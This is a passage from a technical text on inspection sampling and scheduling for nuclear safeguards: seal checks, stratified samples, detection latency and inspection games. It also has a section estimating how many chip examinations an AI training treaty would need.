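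Partial knowledge of how the inspector selects items also helps the operator. Suppose an inspector checks every fourth cask, starting at random from one of the first four, so that each cask has a one in four chance of selection. If four seals are broken, a random sample of 25 casks finds at least one with probability 0.69. But an operator who knows the pattern can break the seals on four casks that are each four places apart. The inspector then checks either all four or none, and finds the broken seals with probability 0.25.

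Inspectors can create such patterns without meaning to. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores where an inspector has to squeeze between hot casks to reach some of the seals, and needs a lifting platform to reach the older metal ones, which are about six metres up. If an inspector skips the 20 most awkward casks, he or she will never find a broken seal on one of them, however many of the other 80 are checked. Drawing the sample from a random number table or by computer prevents tiredness from influencing the choice, provided that the inspector then checks the seals selected.

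The operator must not be able to repair or swap items after learning which ones will be checked. To prevent this, inspectors can draw the sample when they arrive and watch the exits while they work.

Facilities rarely hold one uniform population, so inspectors divide the items into strata, groups of similar items such as drums of powder or finished fuel assemblies, and draw a random sample from each. This keeps a few items that contain a lot of material from being overlooked among thousands that contain little, and it lets inspectors use a separate test for each stratum. The IAEA's uranium plant has seven strata, with samples ranging from 475 items in one to three in another, where each item holds less than half a kilogram.

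A diverter might take a little from every stratum so that no single sample is likely to catch it. The planning formula already allows for this if inspectors plan each stratum as though the whole amount might come from there. Suppose they accept β = 0.05 and the diverter takes half the amount from each of two strata. Each stratum then has half as many altered items as planned for, so the chance of missing them all there rises to the square root of 0.05, or about 0.22. The diverter goes undetected only if inspectors miss the altered items in both strata, and the chance of that is still 0.05 (0.22 × 0.22). The IAEA manual gives three examples of spreading 1,500 kg over the seven strata. The overall chance of a miss is between 0.043 and 0.049, although in single strata it is often far higher.

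The overall detection probability can fall below the planned level because material is stored in whole items. Krieger and colleagues give an example with two classes of fuel, one with 1.5 kg of plutonium per assembly and one with 3 kg. They plan each class separately for a detection probability of 0.9, but a diverter who takes 2 kg from the first class and 6 kg from the second lowers the overall probability to 0.881. The plan for the richer class is based on a diverter opening three assemblies to get all 8 kg from that class, whereas taking 6 kg requires opening only two.

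The older IAEA formula avoids the problem in this case because it leaves the number of altered items as a fraction, 8/3 or about 2.67, instead of rounding it up to three. It gives 172 checks in the richer class, compared with 159 in the plan of Krieger and colleagues, which brings the overall probability back to about 0.90. Krieger and colleagues instead add a few measurements in both classes. This works for every split in whole kilograms, but a split of 4.5 kg and 3.5 kg still falls just below the target, at 0.898. That shortfall hardly matters in practice, but it shows that inspectors should test a stratified plan against mixed strategies before relying on it.

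### An estimate for AI chips

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) applies the large-population formula to a possible treaty on the training of AI models. States would declare their specialised AI chips, each with a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the data centre would have to produce them for examination. Baker asks whether this would take much more work than nuclear inspections.

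Baker assumes that there are 2.5 billion chips and that a serious violation would use between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. If 10,000 are used, the altered share is 4 in a million. With a perfect test, d equals that share, 0.000004, so 90% detection requires 2.3/d, or about 576,000, examinations. If 100,000 are used, it requires a tenth as many, about 57,600. Baker rounds these figures to 580,000 and 58,000.

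For comparison, Baker counts 25,000 seals that the IAEA verified in a year and estimates that its inspectors examine another 140,000 items. The higher chip figure is about three and a half times that total, and the lower one is about a third of it. He calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope and warns against treating it as a robust prediction.

Baker's formula assumes that inspectors might draw the same chip twice. This hardly matters, since drawing without replacement would reduce the 576,000 examinations by fewer than a hundred. The result depends much more on the ratio of chips in the violation to chips in the total stock. Baker deliberately chose a high figure for the stock, 2.5 billion. With 25 million chips and the same violation, 5,800 examinations would be enough in the harder case. If a violation needed only 1,000 chips, the original stock would require 5.8 million examinations.

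The chips in a violation would probably sit together in one or a few data centres. This clustering doesn't lower the chance of detection if inspectors sample at random from the complete list of chips, because a random sample covers every site in proportion to its size. But inspectors would then have to visit practically every site. Baker cites estimates of 100 to 1,000 large data centres in the world, and with 1,000 sites the sample would include about 580 chips from an average site. If inspectors saved on travel by choosing 100 of the 1,000 sites at random, they would miss a violation confined to one site nine times out of ten, even if they examined every chip at the sites they visited. Plant inspectors have a similar problem with pests that infest one corner of a shipment, and NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a North American plant-health manual, has a separate calculation for clustered pests.

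Visiting each of 1,000 sites once a year would be well within the scale of nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA carried out 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. It is much less certain that inspectors would recognise a misused chip. Baker's plan relies on mechanisms built into the chips, but he says that secure, affordable ways of checking them without exposing the owners' secrets still need to be developed. If inspectors recognised only half of the misused chips they examined, they would need about 1.15 million examinations instead of 576,000.

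An undeclared chip cannot be selected for inspection. Baker therefore combines sampling with other measures, including satellite images, monitoring of chip factories and their suppliers, and inspections of suspicious sites. A data centre could also claim that it had just shipped the chips the inspectors asked for, so he suggests requiring it to keep each chip for a minimum time after receiving it.

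The estimate covers one round of examinations a year, which is frequent enough for a violation that lasts a year. But Baker mentions that Google's PaLM language model took about 6,000 chips and two months to train. To catch a two-month, 10,000-chip violation while it was still going on, inspectors would need a full round every two months, or about 3.5 million examinations a year.

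## Choosing how often to inspect

A larger sample makes each inspection more likely to reveal a change, but an inspector with limited time must then visit less often. To balance sample size against frequency, planners need to know how latency depends on the detection probability, p, and the inspection interval, T.

### Evenly spaced inspections

Suppose an inspector comes every T months, and each visit has the same chance p of revealing an existing change, whatever happened at earlier visits. A change made just after one visit goes undetected for at least T. At the next visit the inspector either finds it or, with probability β, misses it, and then the same wait begins again. If M is the mean latency, M = T + βM, so

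M = T/(1 − β) = T/p

If the change starts at a random moment, the wait for the first inspection averages T/2 instead of T, which reduces the mean latency from T/p to T/p − T/2. *Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023) gives the same formula for factories, where staff measure a few products at regular intervals to see whether the process has shifted.

The chance that a change goes undetected through k inspections is β^k. With T = 3 months and p = 0.5, the mean latency is 6 months for a change made just after a visit and 4.5 months for one made at a random moment. The chance that the change is still undetected is 6% after four inspections and 3% after five. An inspector who wants at least a 95% chance of detecting the change needs five inspections, which take 15 months if the change was made just after a visit. All these figures are too low if whatever hides a change from one inspection also tends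 to hide it from the next.

Even spacing makes sense when a change is equally likely to start at any time. For a machine that wears out, the risk rises with age, so later intervals should be shorter. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) works through an example in which a part lasts 200 time units on average. The best schedule has the first check at 123 units, followed by gaps of 77, 70 and 67. Kaio and Osaki also tried three simpler ways of setting the dates, and each kept the expected cost of checks and undetected failure within half a percent of the optimum. Planners probably gain little by calculating the dates more exactly than these simpler methods do.

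### Adding a yearly inventory

In the cask store, inspectors check a sample of seals every quarter and replace the fourth check with a full inventory. For a seal broken just after the inventory, the mean latency in quarters is

1 + β + β² + β³

A broken seal always goes undetected for the first quarter because no one can check it sooner. It stays undetected into the second quarter only if the first check misses it, which has probability β, and into the third only if the first two checks both miss it. The sum stops after four terms because the next inventory finds every broken seal. Without an inventory, the sum would have infinitely many terms and equal 1/p.

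At β = 0.5, the inventory cuts the mean by only about 11 days, from 2 quarters to 1.88, because few breaks get past three such checks. At β = 0.75, it cuts the mean much more, from 12 months to 8.2. The benefit is also larger if seals break at random moments, because some then break shortly before an inventory. In that case, with β = 0.5, the mean falls from 4.5 months to 3.1. In every case, the inventory also limits the latency to 12 months.

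The inventory matters more when there are fewer interim visits. Avenhaus and Krieger describe an IAEA proposal under which each German fuel store would have a yearly inventory and a 20% chance of being selected for one random interim inspection. If that inspection came halfway through the year on average and covered half the seals, a seal broken just after the inventory would have a 10% chance of being found before the next one. The mean latency for such a seal would be 11.4 months, only slightly less than the 12 months with no interim visit. Euratom, the European Union's safeguards authority, also planned one interim inspection a year. With the same timing and coverage, a Euratom inspection that was certain to take place would reduce the mean to 9 months.

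### Dividing a fixed number of checks

Avenhaus and Krieger point out that planners can meet a target for mean latency with a few thorough inspections or many weaker ones. These options may differ in cost, so it helps to fix the number of checks per year, B, and ask how best to divide them among inspections.

Suppose B is 1,200 and each check has a 1% chance of revealing the change (d = 0.01), in a population so large that removing a few items doesn't affect that chance. The table gives latencies in months. "Worst start" means the change begins just after an inspection.

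| Inspections | Checks at each | p | Mean, worst start | Mean, random start | 95th percentile, worst start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1,200 | over 0.999 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| Quarterly | 300 | 0.95 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3 |
| Monthly | 100 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Weekly | about 23 | 0.21 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3 |
| One check every 7.3 hours | 1 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 |

Inspecting in yearly batches detects a change slowly because most of the altered items found are redundant. A yearly batch contains 12 altered items on average, but one is enough to reveal the change. The inspector could have made the other checks months earlier, when they might have caught it. A monthly batch contains one altered item on average, and a weekly batch rarely contains more than one, so few of the items found are redundant.

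The mean cannot fall below one month, however finely the inspector divides the checks. When n is small, p is close to nd. An inspector who makes n checks at a time and B a year comes every n/B years, so the mean latency from the worst start is approximately

(n/B)/(nd) = 1/(Bd)

The batch size cancels out, leaving a floor of 1/(Bd), which here is one-twelfth of a year. Only more checks (a larger B) or a more revealing test (a larger d) can lower this floor, and doubling either B or d halves it.

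The first increases in inspection frequency help the most. Moving from yearly to quarterly inspections cuts the worst-start mean by almost nine months, while moving from monthly to weekly cuts it by about two weeks. The 95th percentile stops improving at an even lower frequency. By the 3/d rule, an inspector needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding the change. At 100 checks a month, that takes three months, whether the inspector makes them in one quarterly batch, three monthly batches or thirteen weekly ones.

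This reasoning treats d as constant, but some changes spread. *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance* deals with an infection whose prevalence grows exponentially. When sampling is frequent, positive samples arrive at a rate equal to the test's sensitivity times the samples per day times the prevalence, which corresponds to Bd. If the test is also perfect and infected hosts are detectable at once, the average prevalence at first detection is the growth rate divided by the number of samples per unit of time. For a fast-growing change, extra checks therefore limit the damage much more than they shorten the delay. For example, if the altered share doubles every month and the inspector makes 100 checks a month, the change affects 0.7% of items on average when it is first detected. With 200 checks a month, the average falls to 0.35%, but detection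 comes only one month sooner, the time the share takes to double.

The case for tiny batches also depends on checks with clear yes-or-no results. Very small batches can fail when measurements are noisy. *On the Most Economical Sample Size for Controlling the Mean* (Weiler, 1952) derived a best batch size for simple control charts. However, *Control Charts and the Efficient Allocation of Sampling Resources* (Reynolds and Stoumbos, 2004) found that single observations are best for charts that accumulate evidence.

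### When only one item is altered

The result is different when only one of N seals is broken, because a sample of n seals drawn without repeats then has p = n/N. T is still n/B years, so T/p is N/B years for every batch size up to a full census. With 100 seals and 100 checks a year, the worst-start mean is 12 months under any of the following schedules.

| Schedule | Mean, worst start | Mean, random start | 95th percentile, worst start | Longest possible |
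|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 seals once a year | 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50 random seals every 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 30 months | no limit |
| 25 random seals every 3 months | 12 months | 10.5 months | 33 months | no limit |
| 1 random seal, 100 times a year | 12 months | 11.9 months | 36 months | no limit |

A large batch can never contain a second broken seal here, so the inspector wastes no checks on finding one. The inspector also avoids checking the same seal twice within a batch. Repeat checks are common when each small sample is drawn afresh from all 100 seals. After 100 single draws, the inspector has checked only 63 different seals on average.

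If the change starts at a random time, the yearly census has a clearly shorter mean delay than the other schedules. T/p is 12 months under every schedule, and a random start reduces the mean delay below that by half an interval, which is six months for the census but less than two days for the single checks. The census is also the only one of the four schedules that puts a hard limit on the delay.

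An inspector who cannot check everything in one visit can spread the census over the year, checking 25 seals each quarter with no repeats until all 100 have been checked. If the order is the same every year, each seal is checked every 12 months, and a break at a random time again goes undetected for a mean of 6 months. If the inspector shuffles the order each year, the mean rises to 6.9 months and the longest possible gap to 21 months, which occurs when a seal is checked in the first quarter of one year and the last quarter of the next. Both figures are lower than with fresh quarterly samples. But an operator who watches the inspector work knows that a seal that has just been checked is safe to break for some time.

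Checking the same 25 seals at every visit would be much worse than drawing a new random sample each time. *Using 'sentinel' plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* makes a similar comparison for crops. In a model where every plant faces the same risk of infection, new random samples work better than repeated checks of the same plants.

Real changes often fall between one altered item and a fixed share of a huge population. As the number of altered items grows, a census finds more of them at once, which strengthens the case for splitting it into smaller, more frequent samples. Suppose ten of 100 seals are broken just after an inspection, and the budget is 100 checks a year. The mean time to detection is 12 months with a yearly census and 3.2 months with quarterly samples of 25.

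### The cost of a visit

So far we have counted only the checks as inspection work. Real visits also require travel, preparation and paperwork, which in the cask store leave only two to three hours of a working day for checking the seals.

Suppose an inspector has 100 hours a year and each check takes five minutes, which would allow 1,200 checks if nothing else took time. Each visit also requires five hours of other work, however many checks the inspector makes. With d = 0.01 as before, the worst-start means are as follows.

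| Visits a year | Checks per visit | p | Mean latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | over 0.999 | 12.0 months |
| 4 | 240 | 0.91 | 3.3 months |
| 8 | 90 | 0.60 | 2.5 months |
| 12 | 40 | 0.33 | 3.0 months |
| 16 | 15 | 0.14 | 5.4 months |

Eight visits give the lowest latency. Beyond that, each extra visit shortens the wait between visits but leaves less time for checking, and the extra misses add more delay than the shorter wait saves. Sixteen visits leave 20 hours for checking, and twenty would leave none. Without the fixed time each visit takes up, latency would have kept falling slightly as the checking was divided among more visits.

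For a single broken seal, fixed work at each inspection strengthens the case for large inspections, because smaller batches did not shorten the mean delay even without it. A census of 100 seals takes 13 hours and 20 minutes, including five hours of other work, so the inspector can do one every 1.6 months. In the worst case, when the seal is broken just after an inspection, the mean and longest delays are both 1.6 months. Monthly samples of 40 seals would use the same 100 hours, but the mean delay would be 2.5 months and the longest delay would have no upper limit.

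Moore, McCarthy and colleagues (2014), in *The Optimal Number of Surveys when Detectability Varies*, study the same division of time for ecologists looking for a rare species. Their time budget is the number of surveys multiplied by the sum of the travel time and search time for each survey. If the species is equally easy to find on every visit, they conclude that observers should visit each site only once, because every further trip takes time away from searching. This conclusion doesn't apply to latency, because their aim is to find the species at some point in the season, however late. Their main result is that when conditions vary unpredictably from day to day, several visits raise the chance that at least one falls on a good day. An inspector whose cameras or instruments work badly on some days has the same reason to spread the checks out, in addition to any benefit from faster detection.

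Technology can also lower the cost of a visit. Avenhaus and Krieger describe electronic seals that inspectors can read from outside the storage hall, which would spare them the heat and radiation between the casks. An auditor of a language model has almost no fixed cost, because a program can send a few prompts at any hour. The auditor can therefore stay close to the floor of 1/(Bd), as long as small batches give clear results.

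### Weighing inspections against delay

If planners can put a price on delay, they can calculate an interval directly instead of starting from a fixed budget. Engineers have long done this for equipment that fails without any outward sign, such as a standby generator. Let c₁ be the cost of one inspection, c₂ the cost of each month a failure goes undetected, and λ the number of failures per month. With perfect inspections, the monthly cost is c₁/T for inspecting plus λc₂T/2 for delay. A textbook chapter, also called *Inspection Policies*, gives the interval at which the total is lowest:

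T = √(2c₁/(λc₂))

This approximation works when failures are rare compared with inspections. If an inspection can miss, the mean delay grows from T/2 to T/p − T/2, and the best interval is shorter. Kaio and Osaki include such misses in their model, and for instantaneous inspections and a constant failure rate it leads to

T = √(2c₁p/((1 + β)λc₂))

Suppose an inspection costs €2,000, an undetected change costs €10,000 a month, and a change starts once every ten years on average. If inspections always find a change that is present, inspecting every 6.9 months minimizes the expected total cost. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of finding the change, the best interval is 4 months. At that interval, inspections cost €500 a month, and delays in detection cost another €500 a month on average.

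Poor estimates do limited harm because the best interval between inspections depends on their square root. Olejarz, Oliveira Roster and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal environmental testing frequency for outbreak surveillance*, make this point about testing wastewater for new pathogens, where they balance the cost of sampling against the cost of a growing outbreak. In the euro example, a planner who overestimates the cost of delay by a factor of four will inspect every 2 months instead of every 4. That doubles the spending on inspections but halves the delay, so the total cost rises by only a quarter.

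For a deliberate change, λ is hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often machines fail, but a person decides whether and when to cheat, perhaps after looking at the inspection schedule. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, draw this distinction for factories that might pollute illegally, and therefore treat inspection as a game between two opponents. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a more cautious solution for an unknown failure probability, which minimises the largest expected cost, but planners still have to estimate the cost of delayed detection. Safeguards planners have mostly avoided estimating either λ or this cost by setting a latency target.

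### From a latency target to a schedule

Given a target, a planner can find the interval or the sample size in a few steps.

1. Set the target, L, as the time to harm minus the time needed to respond. Decide whether it applies to the mean latency or to 95% of changes, and count from just after an inspection if somebody might know the dates.
2. Estimate d for the smallest change that matters. In a small population, use the number of altered items and the exact sampling formula instead.
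3. To find n for a given interval, first work out the p that each inspection needs. For a mean target, p must be at least T/L. For a 95% target, count how many inspections fit into L, round down to a whole number k, and choose n so that β^k is at most 0.05. In a large population this takes about 3/(dk) checks per inspection.
4. To find T for a given sample size, calculate p. For a mean target, T can be at most pL. For a 95% target, find the smallest k for which β^k is at most 0.05 and inspect every L/k.
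5. Add up the checks and visits for a year. If they cost too much, try another interval or relax the target.

Suppose the target is to find 95% of changes within 6 months and d is 0.01. The inspector can make 100 checks every 2 months, 150 every 3 months or 300 every 6 months, all of which need 600 checks a year. Inspecting every 4 months needs 900 checks a year, because only one inspection is certain to fall within the 6 months and so each needs 300 checks. Intervals that divide the target evenly avoid the extra checks.

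If visits are expensive, the six-monthly plan is the cheapest of the three. But its worst-start mean delay is 6.3 months, compared with 3.2 months for the two-monthly plan, so a planner who also cares about average delay may prefer to pay for the extra visits.

If one of 100 seals is broken, quarterly inspections would each have to sample 53 seals, for a total of 212 checks a year, to have a 95% chance of finding it within 12 months. Checking every seal once a year takes 100 checks and gives a 100% chance.

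## Choosing inspection dates against someone who plans around them

An operator who knows the inspection dates has an incentive to start a covert change just after an inspector leaves, because each day of waiting would cut a day from the time the change goes undetected. The inspector can draw the date at random and keep it secret, so the operator no longer knows when it is safe to start. How much this helps depends on how often inspections miss the change and on whether the operator can watch the inspector come and go.

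Mathematicians call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) defines it as a game in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows agreed rules. That party may have an interest in breaking them and plans accordingly. Solving the game means finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

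In "playing for time" games, the inspector tries to detect a violation as early as possible, and the operator tries to delay detection as long as possible. In "critical time" games, the inspector only has to detect the violation before a deadline, such as the conversion time. Avenhaus and Krieger (2018), in a conference paper also called *Inspection Games over Time*, count about 64 possible models once they combine this choice of aim with others, such as whether inspections can miss a violation.

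In their 2010 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Avenhaus and Krieger mostly analyze games in which the payoffs depend on how long a violation goes undetected. They consider a sharp deadline for detection hard to justify because other countries may respond slowly once a violation is detected.

### One surprise visit a year

Their main example is the cask store, which has a full inventory at the start of each year and one interim visit at the end of March, June or September. The operator decides at the start of the year when to break a seal. For now, we assume that the visit reveals any seal broken before that day but misses one broken on the day itself. The table gives the detection latency in months.

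| Seal broken at | Visit in March | Visit in June | Visit in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| End of March | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| End of June | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| End of September | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the operator knows the date, June is the inspector's best choice. The operator can then go undetected for six months by starting either at the beginning of the year or just after the visit. A known visit in March or September would allow nine months.

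The inspector can do slightly better by choosing March with probability 1/3, June with probability 1/2 and September with probability 1/6. A seal broken at the start of the year then goes undetected for an average of 1/3 × 3 + 1/2 × 6 + 1/6 × 9 = 5.5 months, or 11/6 quarters. Breaking it at the end of March or June gives the same average, so the operator gains nothing by preferring one of these three dates to another. A seal broken at the end of September goes undetected for only three months, until the inventory.

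Secrecy shortens the mean latency by only half a month here, because the inspector has just three dates to choose from. *On the Asymptotic Behavior of a Discrete Time Inspection Game* (Krieger, 2008) solves the same game for any number of evenly spaced dates. The mean latency is 5.1 months with five possible dates, 4.7 with 11 (one at the end of each month except the last), and about 4.5 with 100. If the inspector can come at any time, the mean falls to 4/e quarters (about 1.47), or 4.4 months. Avenhaus and Krieger's study gives 3.4 months because of a conversion error.

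The best visit probabilities make waiting one more day to start neither help nor hurt the operator on average. Waiting usually loses the operator a day of undetected time. But if the visit falls on that day, an operator who has waited escapes it and stays undetected until the inventory. The two effects balance when the probability of a visit on a given day is one divided by the number of days left in the year, which is 1/365 on the first day and about 1/182 in the middle of the year. These probabilities add up to 1 after about 7.6 months, so the inspector never visits later than that. The operator never starts later either, because the inventory is too close.

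If two perfect visits can come at any time, the mean time to detection falls to 0.86 quarters, or 2.6 months. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that this is less than the three months they assume it takes to convert spent fuel. But by their formulas, a seal broken just after the inventory still has a 42% chance of going undetected for more than three months.

### When the visit can miss

If the visit misses a broken seal with probability β, and the year has length t₀, the mean latency with one visit at any time is

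t₀e^(−(1−β))

The best visit date is earlier when a visit is more likely to miss the change. An operator who waits until the inspector has gone avoids only a 1 − β chance of being caught, so waiting gains less. The inspector therefore has less reason to delay the visit and more reason to worry about an operator who starts at once and may go unnoticed all year. The probability of a visit on each day must be larger by a factor of 1/(1 − β) to balance the operator's gain and loss from waiting, so the probabilities add up to 1 sooner. With β = 0.5, the last possible visit is 4.7 months into the year instead of 7.6, and the mean latency is 7.3 months.

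To draw a date, the inspector picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and visits at time t₀(1 − e^(−(1−β)u)). The study's printed formula for a single visit has the wrong sign in the exponent, which would put the visit before the start of the year.

With quarterly dates, the inspector should always come in March if β, the probability that an inspection misses the change, is above 2/3. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example, the inspector has two hours, enough to check 24 of the 100 seals, so the detection probability is 0.24 and β is 0.76. The inspector should therefore always come in March, which gives a mean latency of 9.8 months. Avenhaus and Krieger mistakenly take β to be 0.24. With that value, the inspector should choose March 44% of the time and June 56%, and the mean latency would be 6.4 months.

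At this low detection probability, keeping the dates secret hardly matters. With quarterly dates, the mean time undetected is 9.8 months. The best random schedule would cut it only to 9.4 months, even if the inspector could come at any time. Keeping the quarterly dates but checking 48 seals instead of 24 would cut it to 8.1 months.

Avenhaus and Krieger also calculate how many seals inspectors must check to keep the mean at or below two quarters. They compare one, two and three interim visits on quarterly dates, against an operator who can't watch the visits. Three visits use every available date, so their timing can't be randomised.

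| Interim visits | Seals per visit | Seals in total | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 7 hours |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 46 | 138 | 11 hours 30 minutes |

The study gives the last total as 108 seals and about nine hours, but three times 46 is 138 seals. The corrected total strengthens the study's conclusion that one thorough visit is cheapest if each visit has a fixed cost and each seal costs the same to check.

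Avenhaus and Krieger warn that the best number of visits could change if the inspector can't check 84 seals in a day. With two to three hours a day in the hall, checking 84 seals would take three or four days. Two visits of 50 seals would take four to six days in total, and three visits of 46 would take six, so a single visit still takes the least time. But one visit on a quarterly date can't bring the mean time to detection below 5.5 months, even if the inspector checks every seal. A stricter target requires more visits or more possible dates.

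### An operator who watches the inspector

So far the operator has fixed the starting date in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger justify this assumption by the time needed to prepare a diversion. But an operator who has everything ready could wait for the inspector to leave and then start. If there is only one interim visit a year, nobody will check again until the inventory.

A good random schedule can become a bad one if the operator can wait for the visit before making the change. When one perfect visit can come at any time, it comes 4.4 months into the year on average. An operator who waits for it then has an average of 7.6 months before the year-end inventory, compared with six months after an announced mid-year visit.

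To allow for this, Avenhaus and Krieger let the operator start either at once or immediately after a visit. Let n be the number of possible dates, which divide the year into n + 1 equal periods, and let m be the average date of the visit, counted in periods. An operator who starts at once has a mean latency of (1 − β)m + β(n + 1). One who waits for the visit has n + 1 − m. The inspector does best by making the two equal, which gives

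m = (n + 1)(1 − β)/(2 − β)

and a mean latency of

(n + 1)/(2 − β)

With three quarterly dates and perfect detection, the average date is the end of June and the mean latency is two quarters. An announced June visit gives the same mean latency, so the inspector gains nothing by randomising. The next table compares mean latencies in months, assuming perfect detection and the best schedule in each case.

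| Operator and dates | One visit | Two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot watch, quarterly dates | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Cannot watch, any date | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Watches, quarterly dates or any date | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Because only the average date appears in the formula, Avenhaus and Krieger conclude that the inspector may either announce the visit or choose its date at random, provided the average stays the same. Choosing at random is riskier than they suggest. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose between the end of March and the end of September, which keeps the average date at the end of June. An operator who waits until just after the March date goes undetected for nine months if the inspector has already come, and for six if not, because the visit must then be in September. The average delay is 7.5 months. This case is missing from Avenhaus and Krieger's model because the operator in it cannot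 respond to a missed visit date by starting then. Announcing the June visit limits the delay to six months whatever the operator does.

Two random visits are even easier to exploit. The best schedule against an operator who can't observe the visits uses a single random number to set both dates, so anyone who knows the method can work out the second date from the first. Even an operator who just waits for both visits to pass has an average of 4.4 months left, compared with four months under two announced, evenly spaced visits.

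For k visits, the results that Avenhaus and Krieger derive for one, two and three visits follow the pattern

t₀/(1 + k(1 − β))

This is also the time from the last visit to the inventory. Each earlier gap equals the last gap times the detection probability. If two visits each have a 50% chance of finding the broken seal, they should be at the end of March and the end of June, followed by six months without a visit. A seal broken just after the January inventory, the March visit or the June visit then goes undetected for six months on average. Even spacing would be worse because both visits may miss a seal broken early in the year, whereas the inventory always finds it.

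With one broken seal among 100, this mean depends only on the total number of checks in the year, as with regular sampling. Checking 78 seals in one visit or 39 in each of two visits gives a mean of about 2.25 quarters, provided that the inspection dates suit the detection probability in each case.

If the two inspection authorities can't agree on assumptions, Avenhaus and Krieger recommend planning for an operator who watches, because this gives the longest mean latency. The inspectors can then announce their dates, even though the study is about unannounced inspections. The mathematics is sound for an announced schedule, but the recommendation holds only if the operator can't hide the violation before a visit. That condition is reasonable for broken seals, but someone who can restore the original state before a known date, or can tell when a check is under way, may escape detection.

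### Short notice and the 20% rule

The IAEA distinguishes unannounced inspections from short-notice ones, where the operator learns of the visit one to a few days in advance. Avenhaus and Krieger don't model the difference, because it depends on how much an operator could hide in that time. For German fuel stores, the IAEA proposed in 2010 to give 24 hours' notice. It uses short notice where cameras cover the hours between the announcement and the inspector's arrival, and the inspector then reviews the recordings to confirm that nothing improper happened. Notice also makes the visit easier to organise and would allow Euratom to send its own inspectors.

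Not every store would receive such a visit. The IAEA and Euratom agreed on how many inspections each country would get, and Avenhaus and Krieger reconstruct this number as the smallest that gives every store at least a 20% chance of selection. Germany had 16 stores, so three visits to different stores would give each a chance of just under 19%, and four would give 25%. Avenhaus and Krieger allow several visits to the same store and count all arrangements as equally likely, which gives 21% for four visits. The agreement included no explanation of why 20% should be enough.

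In the playing-for-time game, a perfect inspection with a 20% chance of happening has the same effect as an inspection that is sure to happen but misses the change 80% of the time. If the inspection can come at any time and the operator can't observe it, the mean latency is 9.8 months.

Random selection has one advantage against an operator who watches. If the draw allows repeat visits, the operator can't be sure after an inspector leaves that the store won't be inspected again before the inventory. Excluding repeats would save effort but lose this advantage.

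### Detecting a violation before a deadline

The best inspection dates change when the inspector only has to detect the violation by a deadline. Avenhaus and Krieger again consider one perfect visit on a quarterly date, but now the operator wins if the violation lasts longer than three months. The inspector should choose the end of March, June or September with equal probability. An operator who starts at the beginning of the year, or at the end of March or June, loses only if the visit falls on the next quarterly date, so the operator wins two times out of three.

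An inspector who is unsure which aim to plan for would do better to plan for the deadline. Equal probabilities raise the mean latency only from 5.5 to 6 months. But if the inspector uses the playing-for-time probabilities, an operator who cares about the deadline can start at the end of June and win unless the visit is in September, which has only a one-in-six chance. Avenhaus and Krieger reach a similar conclusion by combining both aims in one game. They put the two sets of gains and losses on a common scale and find that conditions that deter the operator in the deadline game also do so in the playing-for-time game.

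Melvin Dresher published the best-known deadline game at the RAND Corporation in 1962. An inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods. The operator can violate once and keeps count of the inspections. Because the violation leaves no trace afterwards, unlike a broken seal, the inspector catches it only by coming in the same period.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) gives a general solution. For example, if there are three periods and one inspection, and the operator loses as much when caught as it gains from a successful violation, the inspector should come in the first period with probability 1/4, in the second with probability 1/4 and in the third with probability 1/2.

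The inspection is most likely to fall in the last period because the operator can violate safely once it has taken place. An operator who violates in the first period succeeds three times out of four, for an average gain of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. One who waits until the last period violates only if the inspector has already come, which happens half the time, so the average gain is also 1/2. If the inspector came earlier more often, waiting would become more profitable.

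Von Stengel also covers repeated violations, such as a series of thefts in which the last one completes the material for a bomb and brings the largest reward. The inspector's best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which is useful because an inspector who was absent during a theft usually can't know it happened. This result requires the penalty for each theft to be proportional to its reward. If the final theft were much more valuable but carried the same penalty as the others, the inspector would need to know how many had already succeeded.

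### What it takes to deter a violation

A schedule that allows some delay before detection may still deter the operator from committing a violation. Suppose the operator gains g for each month a violation goes undetected and loses a fixed amount c when it is detected, which always happens by the inventory. On average, the operator benefits from violating only if the mean latency exceeds c/g, the number of months needed for the gains to cover the loss.

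If one perfect visit a year can come at any time and the operator can't watch, the best random schedule deters cheating when c/g, the operator's break-even time, is above 4.4 months. The threshold rises to six months if the visit is announced for the middle of the year, and to 12 months if there is no interim visit. Secrecy therefore deters operators who can't watch and who break even between 4.4 and six months, whereas an announced mid-year visit would not.

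If the break-even time is long enough, the inspector has some freedom over the date. For an operator who needs eight months to break even, Avenhaus and Krieger's condition allows a perfect visit at any announced date from four to eight months into the year. They also show that, with one perfect visit, the schedule with the lowest mean latency deters whenever deterrence is possible in their model. A planner can therefore choose the dates without knowing c/g, but needs it to tell whether the schedule will deter the operator.

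The outcome also depends on whether the inspector can make a binding commitment to the schedule. The inspector usually prefers compliance to catching a violation, because a violation means that deterrence has failed. Without a commitment, the operator can't always obey in equilibrium, because the inspector would then have no reason to use up an inspection, and violating would become attractive again. Both sides therefore act unpredictably, and some violations occur even while inspections remain.

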